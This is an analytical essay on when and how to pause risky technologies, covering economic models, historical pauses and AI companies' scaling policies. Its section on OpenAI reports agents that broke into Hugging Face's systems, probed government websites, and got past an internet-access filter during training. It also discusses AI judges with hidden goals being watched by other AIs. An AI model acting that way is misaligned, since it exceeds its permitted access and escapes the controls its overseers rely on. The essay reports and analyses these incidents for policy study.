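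A government that has promised to keep the hazard below a ceiling may have less choice about when to pause. If it sets the ceiling at 0.15 a month in that version, a year-long pause works only if it starts between months 13.5 and 15.8. An earlier pause yields too little learning, and a later one starts after the hazard has passed the ceiling. The government would have to recognise this window of about two months while it was still open. The AI Futures Project has a similar worry about waiting until AI can do all programming before slowing down, because developers may have reached more dangerous levels of capability by the time everyone agrees that it can.

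### How far to trust the numbers

The scenario's main inputs are the AI Futures Project's judgments, not measurements. They include the 18-month period, the 75% risk at full speed, the three leading companies and the year of delay. The group spent most of a week on its proposals and offered its figures "for the sake of example". It guessed that its risk cap would reduce the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 40%. Gan derives the productivity of safety research, 2.9 months for each halving, from this guess by assuming that the cap would work like a one-year pause at the start.

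Gan cites surveys of AI researchers whose median estimates of the danger are much lower, at 5% to 10%. If the risk at full speed were 10%, and the ceiling and the productivity of research stayed the same, halving the risk about twice would be enough and would take roughly six months. Gan instead lowers the ceiling in proportion to the risk, which leaves the timetable unchanged. That answers a different question, which is how low a ceiling a year's delay can achieve.

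A monthly ceiling on the hazard can also sound safer than it is. If the hazard stayed at Gan's ceiling for all 30 months, the total chance of catastrophe would be 77%. The risk under learn-then-replay is far lower because the hazard stays well below the ceiling for most of the period. The model also leaves out any danger after the final system exists. Its most useful result, which doesn't depend on any of these figures, is that a government can't promise both a low risk and a short delay if it knows nothing about how well safety research works.

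### Who measures the risk

Everyone can see the hazard in the model, but in practice somebody has to estimate it, and billions of dollars for companies would depend on the estimate. The AI Futures Project would give several independent assessors the same access as employees and take a weighted average of their estimates. It admits that companies would press the assessors to find their AI safe, and that a government could use such subjective judgments to punish a company it disliked.

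Fixed shares of computing power are easier to check, but they measure the danger only indirectly. Weitzman describes the same trade-off in open-pit mining, where inspectors can hardly measure the pollution seeping into the ground but can easily check whether a mine has installed the right equipment. He also points out that it matters who sets the standard. An agency that sets pollution charges can adjust more quickly than a legislature that sets quotas, but it may be more likely to give in to special interests.

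In nuclear energy, food, medicines and aviation, government agencies commonly define how much risk is acceptable, and developers must show that they meet the standard, according to CFG's *Establishing AI risk thresholds*. An unproven product therefore stays off the market by default. The *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (2025) asked 166 experts how to set such limits for AI, and they generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should do it alone. That seems right, but involving more people doesn't settle who declares that a limit has been reached. Three actual deferrals had very different arrangements for this.

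### The recombinant DNA pause

In July 1974 a committee of American scientists led by the biochemist Paul Berg published the letter that began the pause in recombinant DNA experiments. They asked colleagues around the world to put off two kinds of experiment. One would have given bacteria new resistance to antibiotics or the ability to make toxins, and the other would have involved DNA from animal viruses, including some that cause cancer. The pause was to last until scientists understood the hazards better or had ways to contain them.

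This was a vague condition, but the letter also called for an international meeting early the next year, which set a date for discussing the pause without fixing the outcome in advance. About 140 people, most of them biologists, met at Asilomar in California in February 1975. They agreed that most of the work could resume under precautions that grew stricter with the estimated danger, but that scientists should still not attempt a few of the riskiest experiments. In June 1976 the US National Institutes of Health turned this approach into guidelines for the research it funded, with four levels of laboratory containment.

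Most of the people who declared that the milestone had been reached wanted to do the experiments, so they stood to gain from that decision. They also left biological weapons and the ethics of altering human genes off the agenda. The pause was voluntary, so if they had failed to agree, each laboratory would have decided for itself what to do.

There is some evidence that the scientists' interests did not badly distort the result. In 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, halted the higher-risk experiments at Harvard and MIT and asked a panel of local residents to review them. Early in 1977 the residents, who had no careers in the field to protect, reached a conclusion close to the scientists' own. They recommended letting the work go ahead with some extra safeguards.

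The graded rules probably helped as well. Participants at Asilomar only had to decide which precautions suited each kind of experiment, not whether the whole technology was safe. If they were unsure about an experiment, they could place it in a stricter category, and the authorities could move it later. The National Institutes of Health relaxed the guidelines within a few years as evidence of safety accumulated. Graded rules work when mild experiments can go ahead while dangerous ones remain off limits. They would be harder to apply to a single irreversible launch, although a ceiling on AI capability that rises in stages is similar.

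### Why the EU replaced a condition with dates

The European Union's AI Act places special duties on "high-risk" AI systems, such as those used in hiring, education and law enforcement. These duties were due to start on 2 August 2026, or a year later for AI built into certain regulated products. But the standards bodies were running late in writing the technical rules that would help companies comply.

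In November 2025 the European Commission's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025) proposed postponing the duties as part of a wider simplification of the Act. They would not have applied until the Commission issued a decision confirming that "adequate measures in support of compliance" were available, as quoted in William Fry's *EU Digital Omnibus Proposal Key AI Proposals* (2025). Kennedys' *The 2025 European Commission EU digital omnibus package* explains that publishing standards would not have been enough on its own. The duties would have started six months after the decision for stand-alone systems and 12 months after for AI in products. If the Commission made no decision, they would have started anyway on the long-stop dates of 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028 respectively.

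The national governments, meeting in the Council, agreed their position on 13 March 2026 (Digital Policy Alert, *Design requirements for high-risk AI systems in Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation*). They and the European Parliament both wanted fixed dates instead (Lewis Silkin, *The latest on the Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). The final law, which took effect on 27 July 2026 (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026), sets the start dates at 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028.

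The most likely reason for the change is that companies couldn't plan around the condition. CADE's *EU’s Digital Omnibus proposes major delay to AI Act high-risk rules* called it a "moving target", because the Commission could start the countdown to the deadline at any time and leave some firms only six months to comply. SCL's *European Commission issues much anticipated Digital Omnibus* (2025) warned that the uncertain timing could complicate a law meant to simplify the rules.

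The lawmakers gave up very little in return. The fixed dates are the same as the Commission's long-stop dates, so they lost only the possibility of an earlier start. For stand-alone systems, an earlier start would have required the Commission to declare the measures ready before 2 June 2027, barely ten months after the law took effect. Because the standards were already late, this possibility had little value.

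Fixed dates also took the decision away from the Commission. Because the Commission issues some of the guidance that companies need, it would partly have been judging whether its own work was finished. It might have wanted to say yes to show that it had done its job, or to delay the decision to please businesses that disliked the rules.

The lawmakers had their own deadline, because the original duties would have started on 2 August 2026 if they hadn't agreed. The new law took effect six days earlier. The deadline probably helped to produce a decision, since nearly everyone involved wanted to postpone companies' duties. The countries negotiating the Mining Code did not share an interest in avoiding what would happen if they missed their deadline.

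The 16-month postponement delays the rules' protection and also limits which systems they cover. Under the Commission's proposal, systems already on the market before the start date are exempt from the duties unless their design later changes significantly, according to Inside Privacy's *European Commission’s proposal to revise the EU’s AI rules*. This exemption would also apply to systems that companies bring to market during the delay.

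### Waiting for a consensus

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published the Statement on Superintelligence, whose signatories included the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. It sets no dates, but calls for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until there is "strong public buy-in" and "broad scientific consensus" that it can be done safely and controllably.

If governments adopted the Statement as it stands, the ban would continue by default. Doubt would then favour caution, unlike with the smallpox stocks, where disagreement kept the virus in existence. But the Statement binds nobody, so in practice companies carry on by default.

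The Statement also doesn't name anyone to judge whether its conditions have been met. Somebody would have to choose which scientists to ask and how many must agree. Scientists who work for AI companies may gain from lifting a ban, while those whose funding depends on the danger may gain from keeping it. Public support is easier to measure, but it can change quickly. One favourable year could be enough to lift the ban, and nobody could withdraw a superintelligence if opinion then changed again.

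These gaps are less serious in a public appeal than they would be in a law. The signatories disagree about a great deal, and many would probably not have signed a text that specified a voting rule. Leaving such questions open made agreement easier, but whoever turns the appeal into law will have to answer the hardest ones, a trade-off that Ginsburg and Dixon describe.

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is more detailed but has some of the same problems. The group presents it as a recommendation, not a prediction. Under its "Plan A", the United States and China agree to delay superintelligence until 2040. They would raise a shared ceiling on AI capability step by step, then pause in the mid-2030s at about the level of top human experts until researchers knew how to make a superintelligence safe. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group, would let the pause continue indefinitely if they never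 found out, according to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*. The year 2040 is therefore when researchers meet the condition in the scenario, not a deadline for ending the pause.

Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, written by a contributor to the plan, doubts that such a pause could last for ever. Arms agreements tend to break down, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran held for barely two years before the United States left. Chips and algorithms also keep improving, so developers may eventually be able to train a dangerous system on equipment too small for inspectors to find. The post suggests that the two countries should aim to get what they need from the deal within a decade or two. A pause like this is temporary even if the deal sets no end date, and by default the race resumes when it ends. The plan tries to make a renewed race less dangerous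 by arranging for computers built during the deal to be destroyed if it collapses.

Plan A also has an unusual choice of judge, the expert-level AI systems that would do most of the safety research. The writer suggests that if these systems said it would take until 2100 to be sure, people should give them that long. But the systems might have goals of their own that one answer would serve better than the other. Plan A would keep them in closely guarded data centres and have AI systems from other companies and countries watch their work. Those precautions might stop a system from escaping, but people would still need a way to check its conclusions without trusting another AI.

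## Keeping to the plan when the milestone arrives

Even if everyone agrees that a technology has reached the milestone, the people who have to carry out the plan may no longer want to. A plan is *time-inconsistent* if it was the best available when its makers adopted it, but they prefer something else when the time comes to act on it.

Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, showed that a government can abandon its plan even if it never changes its aims and correctly foresees the effects of its actions. In one of their examples, a government doesn't want anyone to live on a flood plain and would prefer not to build dams there. People know that if enough of them build houses, the government will find it worthwhile to protect them. So they build the houses, and the government then builds the dams.

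A regulator who promises to halt a technology at a certain level of capability can end up in the same position. Suppose going past that level would bring benefits of 6 and expected harm of 10, so halting is the right plan. Before the technology reaches that level, however, firms can spend 3 on plant and staff that would raise the benefits to 12. The firms would keep the benefits and bear none of the harm. The table shows the total for society.

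| At the threshold | Firms held back | Firms invested |
|---|---|---|
| The regulator halts | 0 | −3 |
| The regulator lets them continue | −4 | −1 |

If firms have held back, the regulator does best to halt. If they have invested, it does best to let them continue, because the 3 is lost either way and halting now means giving up 12 instead of 6. Firms can work this out in advance. Those that expect one another to invest will do so if they see more than a one-in-four chance that the regulator will let them continue. Society then ends up with −1 instead of the 0 it could have had if firms had believed the announcement.

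Kydland and Prescott's general version shows what the regulator leaves out when it decides at the threshold. Let *x*₁ be what firms do early, *x*₂ what they do late, π₂ the regulator's late decision, and *S* the total for society. The missing term is

(∂*x*₁/∂π₂) × [∂*S*/∂*x*₁ + (∂*S*/∂*x*₂)(∂*x*₂/∂*x*₁)]

The first part is how much firms' early decisions depend on what they expect the regulator to do. The part in square brackets is how much those early decisions matter to society. If either is zero, the regulator can safely wait until the milestone to decide. The problem is therefore worst for technologies that need heavy investment in advance.

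Changing the plan is sometimes right. If researchers found during the delay that the expected harm was only 5, the regulator should let firms continue, since the purpose of waiting was to learn such things. A useful test is whether the regulator would have changed its mind if nobody had invested. Policymakers can also allow for news in advance. The St. Louis Fed's *Rules vs. Discretion* explains that a rule can set out different responses to different circumstances. Koh and Sanguanmoo's speed limit goes further, since their regulator never has a reason to replace it.

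### Why people keep postponing

The opposite failure is to put off a decision repeatedly. One cause is *present bias*, in which people give everything in the future less weight than today, whether it is one year away or ten.

Suppose closing a dangerous plant costs 10 whenever it is done, and each year of delay adds 2 in damage the following year. Closing it now costs 10 and closing it next year costs 12, so an official who weighs present and future costs equally closes it now. An official who counts future costs at 70% of their value sees next year's 12 as 8.4 and waits. She sincerely intends to act next year, because waiting one more year would raise the discounted cost to 9.8. But next year she faces the original choice again, and again she waits.

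An official who understands her own bias does somewhat better. If she expects nobody to close the plant for another three years, waiting feels like 11.2 to her, so she closes it now. She would still accept a two-year delay.

Unbiased officials can produce the same result if their terms are short. Suppose each serves four years and cares only about costs during her term. Closing the plant costs her 10, while keeping it open costs at most 8, so she leaves the closure to her successor. After three terms the damage comes to 24. The World Health Assembly's extensions of the deadline for destroying the smallpox stocks look similar, although the two countries that held the virus also wanted to keep it.

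### A hard limit with freedom on one side

A strict rule prevents both failures, but it also stops people from responding to what they learn. In *Commitment vs. Flexibility*, Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) worked out the best compromise for a person who wants to save but will be tempted to spend. Her need for money varies from year to year, and only she will know how great it is. She should leave herself completely free if she faces no temptation, and fix her spending in advance if she has nothing to learn about her needs. When both matter, the best rule is often to require her to save a minimum amount and let her do as she likes above it.

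The same model fits an AI company that divides its computing power between products, which bring benefits now, and safety research, which brings them later. Let θ be how badly the company needs computing power for products this year. Whoever writes the rule wants to maximise θ*U* + *W*, where *U* is the value of the products and *W* the value of the safety research. The managers who apply it will maximise θ*U* + β*W*, where β is less than one because they are biased towards the present. The best rule is then a minimum share for safety research, much like one of the AI Futures Project's proposals, and managers are free to exceed it.

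Suppose that θ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0.5 and 1.5, and that β is 0.9. A manager whose true need is 1.4 will act like an unbiased person whose need is 1.4/0.9, or about 1.56. The need never exceeds 1.5, so nothing the manager could have learned would justify what she wants to do. The best limit is a little stricter than this reasoning alone implies. It starts to bind when the need reaches about 1.23, which happens in 27% of years. If β is 0.7, the best limit binds in 69% of years.

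The simple limit is best only if high needs don't become rare too quickly. If *f* is the probability density of θ, the condition is

θ*f*′(θ)/*f*(θ) ≥ −(2 − β)/(1 − β)

for every need below the point where the limit binds. The right-hand side is −11 when β is 0.9 and about −4.3 when it is 0.7, so the condition is easy to meet when the bias is small. The model also assumes that needs have an upper bound. If they don't, and extreme emergencies are common enough, complete freedom can be best. Ambrus and Egorov, in *Comment on “Commitment vs. Flexibility”*, later corrected two of the results by showing that the best rule may include *money burning*, a deliberate waste of resources attached to some choices. In practice this could be a penalty for taking the most permissive option.

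For technology thresholds, the result suggests drawing a firm line at the point that no plausible news would justify passing, and leaving room for judgment on the safe side of it. It also gives a reason to be suspicious of exceptions for urgent cases, because the most biased decision-makers will claim that their cases are urgent.

The limit in this model applies to what managers do, which outsiders can see. Many AI thresholds, by contrast, take effect only when the company itself declares that its model has a certain capability, which gives the company a reason not to declare it. If outsiders could check the facts, the rule could depend on them, and nobody would have to choose between commitment and flexibility.

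### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, published its Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023. The policy required stricter safeguards if a model reached a stated level of capability, such as being able to help people make biological weapons, and a pause if the company couldn't provide them in time. Williams and Freund, in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, note that a footnote allowed an exception, at first only in an "extreme emergency". From the second version, in October 2024, Anthropic could also lower its safeguards if a rival was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

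The policy did bind the company in May 2025. Anthropic could no longer make a good case that its models carried a low risk of helping novices make such weapons, so it applied the next level of safeguards, called ASL-3, which included filters to block dangerous requests and answers. Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and later led the rewriting of the policy, believes the company would not have made its models so hard to trick without something very like the policy (*Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, 2026). But in the same month, Anthropic loosened the standard slightly by no longer requiring ASL-3 security to protect against sophisticated insiders, according to the list of changes in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

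The next levels would have been much harder to meet. Staff generally understood them to require protection against theft by state-backed hackers, and the company's leaders thought their models had a reasonable chance of reaching the relevant capabilities within two years. Karnofsky saw no plausible way to provide that protection in time without pausing development, perhaps for years, or slowing it just as much.

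On 24 February 2026, Anthropic dropped the pledge to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

- *The thresholds were ambiguous.* Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it couldn't show that the risk was low, but nor could it show that the risk was high. It supported a long laboratory trial, but the results were unclear, and such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the end.
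- *Governments had not acted.* The company had hoped that reaching a threshold would help persuade other companies and governments to act too. Instead, policymakers had turned towards competitiveness and growth.
- *One company could not meet the highest standards alone.* It cited a report by the research organisation RAND, which found that the strictest level of security was "currently not possible".

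Karnofsky added that the pledge distorted the company's judgment. Declaring a model over the line could have done enormous commercial damage for little public benefit, so he felt great pressure to find that it wasn't. He doesn't think the company made unreasonable decisions as a result, but any threshold that a company applies to itself has this weakness.

Critics replied that a promise Anthropic could change at will had never been a commitment. In comments under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, one reader recalled employees telling him more than a dozen times that the policy bound the company "to a mast", as Ulysses was bound before his ship passed the Sirens. Another pointed to the financial interests of the people making the decision. Williams and Freund worry that the change makes Anthropic more likely to release a dangerous model, and that other companies will weaken their own promises.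 They still came to accept the change, partly because they had never thought a pause was likely. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, also preferred that Anthropic back away from the promise openly rather than break it quietly later.

The retreat only partly fits Kydland and Prescott's model, in which a plan is best when it is made but not when the time comes to follow it. Karnofsky says he never wanted a responsible company to stop while others carried on, so for him, at least, pausing alone was never the best plan. Anthropic had also learned more about how hard capabilities are to measure, which is a good reason to redesign a threshold but a weaker reason to remove the consequence of crossing it. The timing fits the model better, because Anthropic kept the rule when it required safeguards the company could manage, and openly changed it before reaching the levels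 at which the rule might have required a pause.

Version 3.4, which took effect in July 2026, keeps some conditional promises to delay. Anthropic will delay if it has a model that can automate AI research and clear evidence that no rival will soon have one. It will then wait until it has a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If every rival with such a model can make a strong safety argument, Anthropic will also delay if necessary to match them. Otherwise it would "strongly consider" a pause. It now publishes nonbinding safety goals and, every three to six months, a report on the risks of its models.

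### OpenAI's Critical threshold

OpenAI's rule requires less than Anthropic's old one did. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework v2*, a model that reaches the "High" level of a dangerous capability must have adequate safeguards before release. A model that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development, even if the company has no plans to release it. An internal safety group makes recommendations and OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, according to *Updating our Preparedness Framework*.

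The Critical threshold first mattered in 2026. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its unreleased model Astra was at that level. Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported that the company had already begun to tighten security while developing the model, and Reuters reported that OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that didn't meet the stricter controls.

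On 1 September OpenAI confirmed the designation. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) explains that the designation means the model, given suitable tools and access, can find previously unknown weaknesses in a wide range of well-defended systems and work out how to exploit them without step-by-step human direction. Two days later, AFP reported that the company had begun releasing the model, now called GPT-6 Astra. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that OpenAI kept the strongest cyber tools for a small group of testers and warned that the public version's safeguards might also interrupt legitimate work.

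So the rule affected how OpenAI developed and released Astra, but the framework did not require the company to stop the release when the model crossed the threshold. The company's leaders decided whether the safeguards were good enough. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported that they were also rewriting the framework at the time, because models were approaching or reaching its highest thresholds. A rewrite could make the rules stricter, but the company was revising its highest threshold just as a model first reached it.

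OpenAI did stop some work that summer, mostly for other reasons. During a test of their hacking skills in July, its agents (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some of its training for two weeks, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) gives both the break-in and the early evidence about Astra as reasons for strengthening the company's safeguards.

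A second pause followed in September. The Press Trust of India reported that an agent in training had got past a filter on its internet access on 20 September and questioned an outside chatbot. OpenAI stopped that training run and said it would pause other training, testing and use of its most capable models wherever they could use tools. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to earlier incidents in which agents had probed US government websites. OpenAI said it would resume training when it was confident that it had additional safeguards, so the company would again decide for itself whether its condition had been met. Reuters, citing the *Wall Street Journal*, reported on 28 September that OpenAI had also shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October, after the model failed to stay reliably within its authorised limits in internal tests.

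The table separates the decisions that followed a rule from those the companies made afresh.

| Decision | What the company did | Main basis |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Applied ASL-3 safeguards | Its existing rule |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Removed the pledge to pause | Fresh judgment |
| OpenAI, August–September 2026 | Tightened controls on Astra, then released it with limits | Its existing rule |
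| OpenAI, August 2026 | Paused some training for two weeks | Fresh judgment, influenced by the threshold |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Paused work with tools | Fresh judgment after incidents |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Shelved GPT-6.1 Astra | Fresh judgment after tests |

The existing rules led both companies to add safeguards while they kept developing. The companies decided on the broadest stops at the time, without a rule requiring them, which counts against the view that companies will never stop unless they have bound themselves in advance. But OpenAI acted mostly after its agents had caused trouble that outsiders could see. A rule made in advance is most valuable when the first serious incident might be the irreversible one, because nobody can then rely on such a warning.

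### Making a plan hold

A company can rewrite its own policy whenever its board agrees, but only a legislature can release it from a law. Anthropic points out that governments, including those of California and New York, have begun to require developers to publish their plans for managing catastrophic risk. A duty to publish a plan doesn't by itself determine what the plan must contain. Illinois has a different kind of requirement, in a 2026 law on audits of AI developers. A company legally required to undergo audits can't drop them when they become inconvenient, but it doesn't have to stop after a bad audit unless the law also requires it to.

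Outside auditors can help with the problem Karnofsky described, because they don't lose a product by declaring that a model has crossed a threshold. Anthropic's policy requires outside review only when a risk report covers a model that can automate AI research and the company has removed important information from the public version. A trust set up to oversee the company's mission can also ask for a review. Reviewers aren't allowed to have a financial interest in Anthropic, and they publish their conclusions, but they can't block a release. Giving auditors that power would make a company's promise much harder to escape, though the public would then depend on the auditors' competence and independence.

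Penalties can work even if they are never imposed. In the flood-plain version of the technology threshold, the regulator gains 2 by giving way after firms have invested. A penalty of more than 2 for giving way would make it halt instead, and firms would expect this and not invest. Deterring the firms directly would take a penalty of more than 9, their gain if the regulator gives way. Binding the regulator may therefore be easier than punishing the firms. Competitors outside the regulator's reach would change this calculation.

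For a present-biased official, the timing of the penalty matters as well as its size. The official with the dangerous plant sees acting as 1.6 worse than waiting, so an immediate fine of more than 1.6 would make her act. A fine paid a year later would have to be more than about 2.3, because she discounts everything in the future.

A *sunset clause* makes a rule or permission expire on a set date unless somebody renews it. This can limit the harm from a badly designed commitment, one of Karnofsky's worries about binding promises. It can also end repeated postponement, if the permission to wait is hard to renew and its expiry leads to action. The US ban on new internet taxes had an expiry date, but Congress renewed it easily and eventually made the ban permanent.

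## Waiting when a rival can move first

A government that can hold its own officials and firms to a plan may still face a rival it can't bind. In the deployment example, the government compared deploying now with deploying next year, when it would know more. If a rival may deploy in the meantime, the government has to compare deploying now with the risk of deploying second. Acting early to prevent a rival from acting first is called *pre-emption*.

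Suppose two countries face the choice in that example, with three changes. This year's benefit is 2 instead of 1. The first country to deploy takes all the gains, or the two split them if they deploy together. And if the technology turns out badly, both countries lose 12, whoever deployed it. A country without a rival should still wait, because waiting is worth 6 and deploying now is worth 3.2. With a rival, each country's payoffs are:

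| This country's choice | If the rival waits | If the rival deploys |
|---|---|---|
| Wait | 3 | −4.8 |
| Deploy now | 3.2 | −0.8 |

If both wait, they learn the outcome and each has an even chance of winning next year, so waiting is worth half of 6. Deploying is better whatever the rival does, so both countries deploy and end up with −0.8, which is worse than if nobody had invented the technology. They are no more impatient than before and would learn just as much by waiting, but waiting has lost its option value because neither can count on still having the choice next year.

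### When both sides suffer the catastrophe

In the right-hand column, both payoffs include the expected loss of 4.8. A country whose rival is about to deploy faces that loss either way, so the loss can't affect its decision. Tan (2026) bases a model of the race to artificial general intelligence on this point in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, first released in December 2025 and revised in May 2026.

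Let *V* be the value of the technology, π the chance that it is safe, *D* what a catastrophe would cost each side, and *I* the cost of deploying. If the winner takes everything, the payoffs are:

- First to deploy: π*V* − (1 − π)*D* − *I*
- Second: −(1 − π)*D*

The catastrophe term is the same in both lines, so it cancels when a country compares them. Going first is better than coming second whenever *V* is above *I*/π, however large *D* is. But going first is better than no one deploying only if *V* is above (*I* + (1 − π)*D*)/π. Tan calls the range between these two thresholds the "suicide region", because countries in it deploy even though they expect a loss.

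Suppose deploying costs 10 and is safe 80% of the time, and a catastrophe would cost each country 200. The thresholds are then 12.5 and 62.5. If the technology is worth 50, going first is worth −10 and coming second −40, so each country tries to go first. If a catastrophe would cost 1,000, the upper threshold rises to 262.5 and the lower one doesn't change. A worse catastrophe therefore widens the range between the thresholds without slowing either country down.

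A country can even have reason to deploy sooner if it thinks its own system is safer than its rival's. If it thinks its own would be safe 80% of the time and its rival's only 70%, it gains another 20 from going first (the 10-point difference multiplied by the loss of 200). It would then deploy even a worthless technology to stop its rival from deploying a more dangerous one.

These results depend on the assumption that the rival will deploy if this country doesn't. Tan says he is modelling a race already under way, in which the other side accelerates by default, so the model excludes the possibility that this country waits and nobody deploys. He also assumes that both sides suffer equally and that the loser gets almost nothing. In a nuclear standoff, by contrast, a country that doesn't strike first can expect to survive, so a more destructive war is a stronger deterrent.

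In the two-country table, the size of the loss affects a country's choice only in the left-hand column, where its rival waits. A country that deploys then creates a danger that neither would otherwise have faced. If the loss were 20 instead of 12, deploying alone would be worth 0 and waiting together would still be worth 3, so each country would wait if it expected the other to. Tan has shown that fear of a catastrophe can't stop countries from deploying if each assumes the other will, but this doesn't settle whether they have to assume it.

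Tan proposes changing the payoffs. One way is to share the prize. In the example with a loss of 200, the country in second place would have to receive about 44% of the prize before its rival would wait as long as is best for the two together. Another is to require whoever deploys first to put down a deposit, which it loses if it deploys without an independent safety certificate. The ideal deposit is twice *D*. Tan admits that nobody could pay that much for a global catastrophe, though a smaller deposit would help. He expects a "warning shot", a limited disaster that frightens everyone, to achieve little unless governments respond by changing the payoffs. That seems too pessimistic if the two sides can still wait together, because a larger expected loss gives each side a reason to wait.

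### When self-interest favours a moratorium

Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, let both sides choose. Each of two states either races towards superintelligence, accepting a 15% risk of catastrophe if it wins, or pauses to make its system safe. A state that pauses is slower but can still win, and if it does, there is no catastrophe. If its rival is pausing, a state does best to pause as well when

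*C* ≥ [*W*/(1 − *s*)] × [1 − e^(−(1 − *s*)/σ)] × (1 − *P*) − 1

where:

- *C* is how bad losing control would be, compared with how good it would be to win safely.
- *W* is the winner's advantage. At 1 the loser gets nothing, and at 0.7 it gets 30% of what the winner gets.
- *s* is the chance that a racing winner avoids catastrophe, here 0.85.
- σ is the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence.
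- *P* is the state's chance of winning if both make the same choice.

A second formula gives the higher value of *C* at which a state should pause even if its rival races. For two equally capable states, the thresholds are:

| Conditions | Pause if the rival pauses | Pause even if the rival races |
|---|---|---|
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.1 | 1.6 | 8.9 |
| Winner takes all, σ = 0.2 | 0.8 | 2.2 |
| Loser gets 30%, σ = 0.1 | 0.8 | 5.9 |

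In the first row, both states race if losing control would be less than 1.6 times as bad as winning would be good. If it would be more than 8.9 times as bad, both pause even if they don't trust each other. Between those thresholds, each pauses if it expects the other to pause, and races otherwise. Greater uncertainty lowers both thresholds because cutting corners then does less to improve a state's chances.

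A lead makes the front-runner more willing to pause and the laggard less willing. If σ is 0.1 and the front-runner would win 88% of the time when both make the same choice, the front-runner should pause once *C* reaches about 1.4, whatever its rival does. The laggard won't pause until *C* reaches about 3.6, even if the front-runner has paused. Between those values, the front-runner pauses and the laggard keeps going.

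The two papers disagree mainly about what a pause can achieve. In Tan's model, a country that holds back can't affect the danger, because its rival launches anyway. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, a country that holds back lowers the danger, because it may still win, and do so safely. That assumption makes a moratorium look better than it should, since under a moratorium nobody is supposed to win for a long time.

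The paper is a preprint that has not been peer-reviewed, and two of its seven writers are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. It treats the race as a single decision by two unified states and notes that more competitors would probably make a pause harder to sustain. Its evidence that governments are coming to see a higher *C* consists of opinion polls, expert statements and the AI safety institutes founded in 2023 and 2024. These show concern, but a government can fund a safety institute and still want to win the race. A companion article, *The Selfish Moratorium*, from the Chair Ethics and AI at KU Leuven, concedes that the major powers still seem to think the benefits of racing are larger, and that problems of trust and verification could prevent a pause even if both sides wanted one.

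The philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2026), who works at Anthropic but writes in a personal capacity, uses a simpler example. A country thinks there is a 50% chance of human extinction if it rushes to superintelligence first, 60% if its rival does, and 10% if both go slowly. It should rush if its rival is rushing, but it may prefer to go slowly if its rival is willing to do the same. Game theorists call this a *stag hunt*, after hunters who can catch a stag only if they all stay at their posts.

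Whether the country faces a stag hunt depends on how bad it thinks a world led by its rival would be. Suppose a world led by its own side is worth 100, extinction is worth 0, and going slowly together leads to something halfway between its own leadership and its rival's. Rushing while the rival waits is worth 50. Waiting together is worth more only if a world led by the rival is worth more than about 11. At these odds, a government that thinks life under its rival would be hardly better than extinction will race whatever the rival does.

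A country may be wrong about its rival's plans. A reader of *The Selfish Moratorium* commented that the race is mostly an American idea, and that China is more interested in spreading cheap models through its industry. If that is right, the United States could be hurrying to pre-empt a country that isn't racing it.

### The hydrogen bomb, 1949–1955

American officials faced this kind of decision after the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb in August 1949. Some scientists and politicians wanted a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. An atomic bomb gets its energy by splitting heavy nuclei, while a hydrogen bomb uses an atomic explosion to fuse light ones, and designers can make it almost as powerful as they like.

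The Atomic Energy Commission asked its General Advisory Committee, chaired by the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer, whether to start a crash programme to build a hydrogen bomb. At the end of October 1949, all eight members present advised against it, although they thought a determined effort would probably succeed within five years. Six wanted the United States to promise never to build the weapon. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, wanted that promise to depend on how the Soviet Union responded to a proposal that both countries renounce it. They thought existing instruments would probably detect a test by anyone who broke such a pledge, and that America's atomic bombs would be enough to retaliate with.

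On 31 January 1950, President Truman met three senior advisers for about seven minutes. By one participant's account, he asked whether the Russians could build the hydrogen bomb, and when they said yes, he replied that the United States had no choice. He announced the same day that work would continue. Nobody had a workable design until Edward Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found one in early 1951.

The United States still had to decide whether to test the hydrogen bomb. In 1952 a State Department panel on disarmament, again chaired by Oppenheimer, proposed postponing the first full test, planned for that autumn, and seeking an agreement with the Soviet Union that neither country would test one. The panel thought the test would be a point of no return. The test was also due just before a presidential election, so a departing president would be making the decision for his successor. Truman's senior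 advisers rejected the proposal in October.

On 1 November 1952 the United States exploded a device called Mike on an island in the Pacific. The explosion had the force of 10.4 million tons of TNT, roughly 700 times that of the Hiroshima bomb, and destroyed the island. Mike weighed about 80 tons, so it was not yet a usable weapon. In August 1953 the Soviet Union tested a bomb that drew part of its energy from fusion and yielded about 400,000 tons. In November 1955 it tested a true two-stage hydrogen bomb, which yielded 1.6 million tons.

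### Was an opportunity missed?

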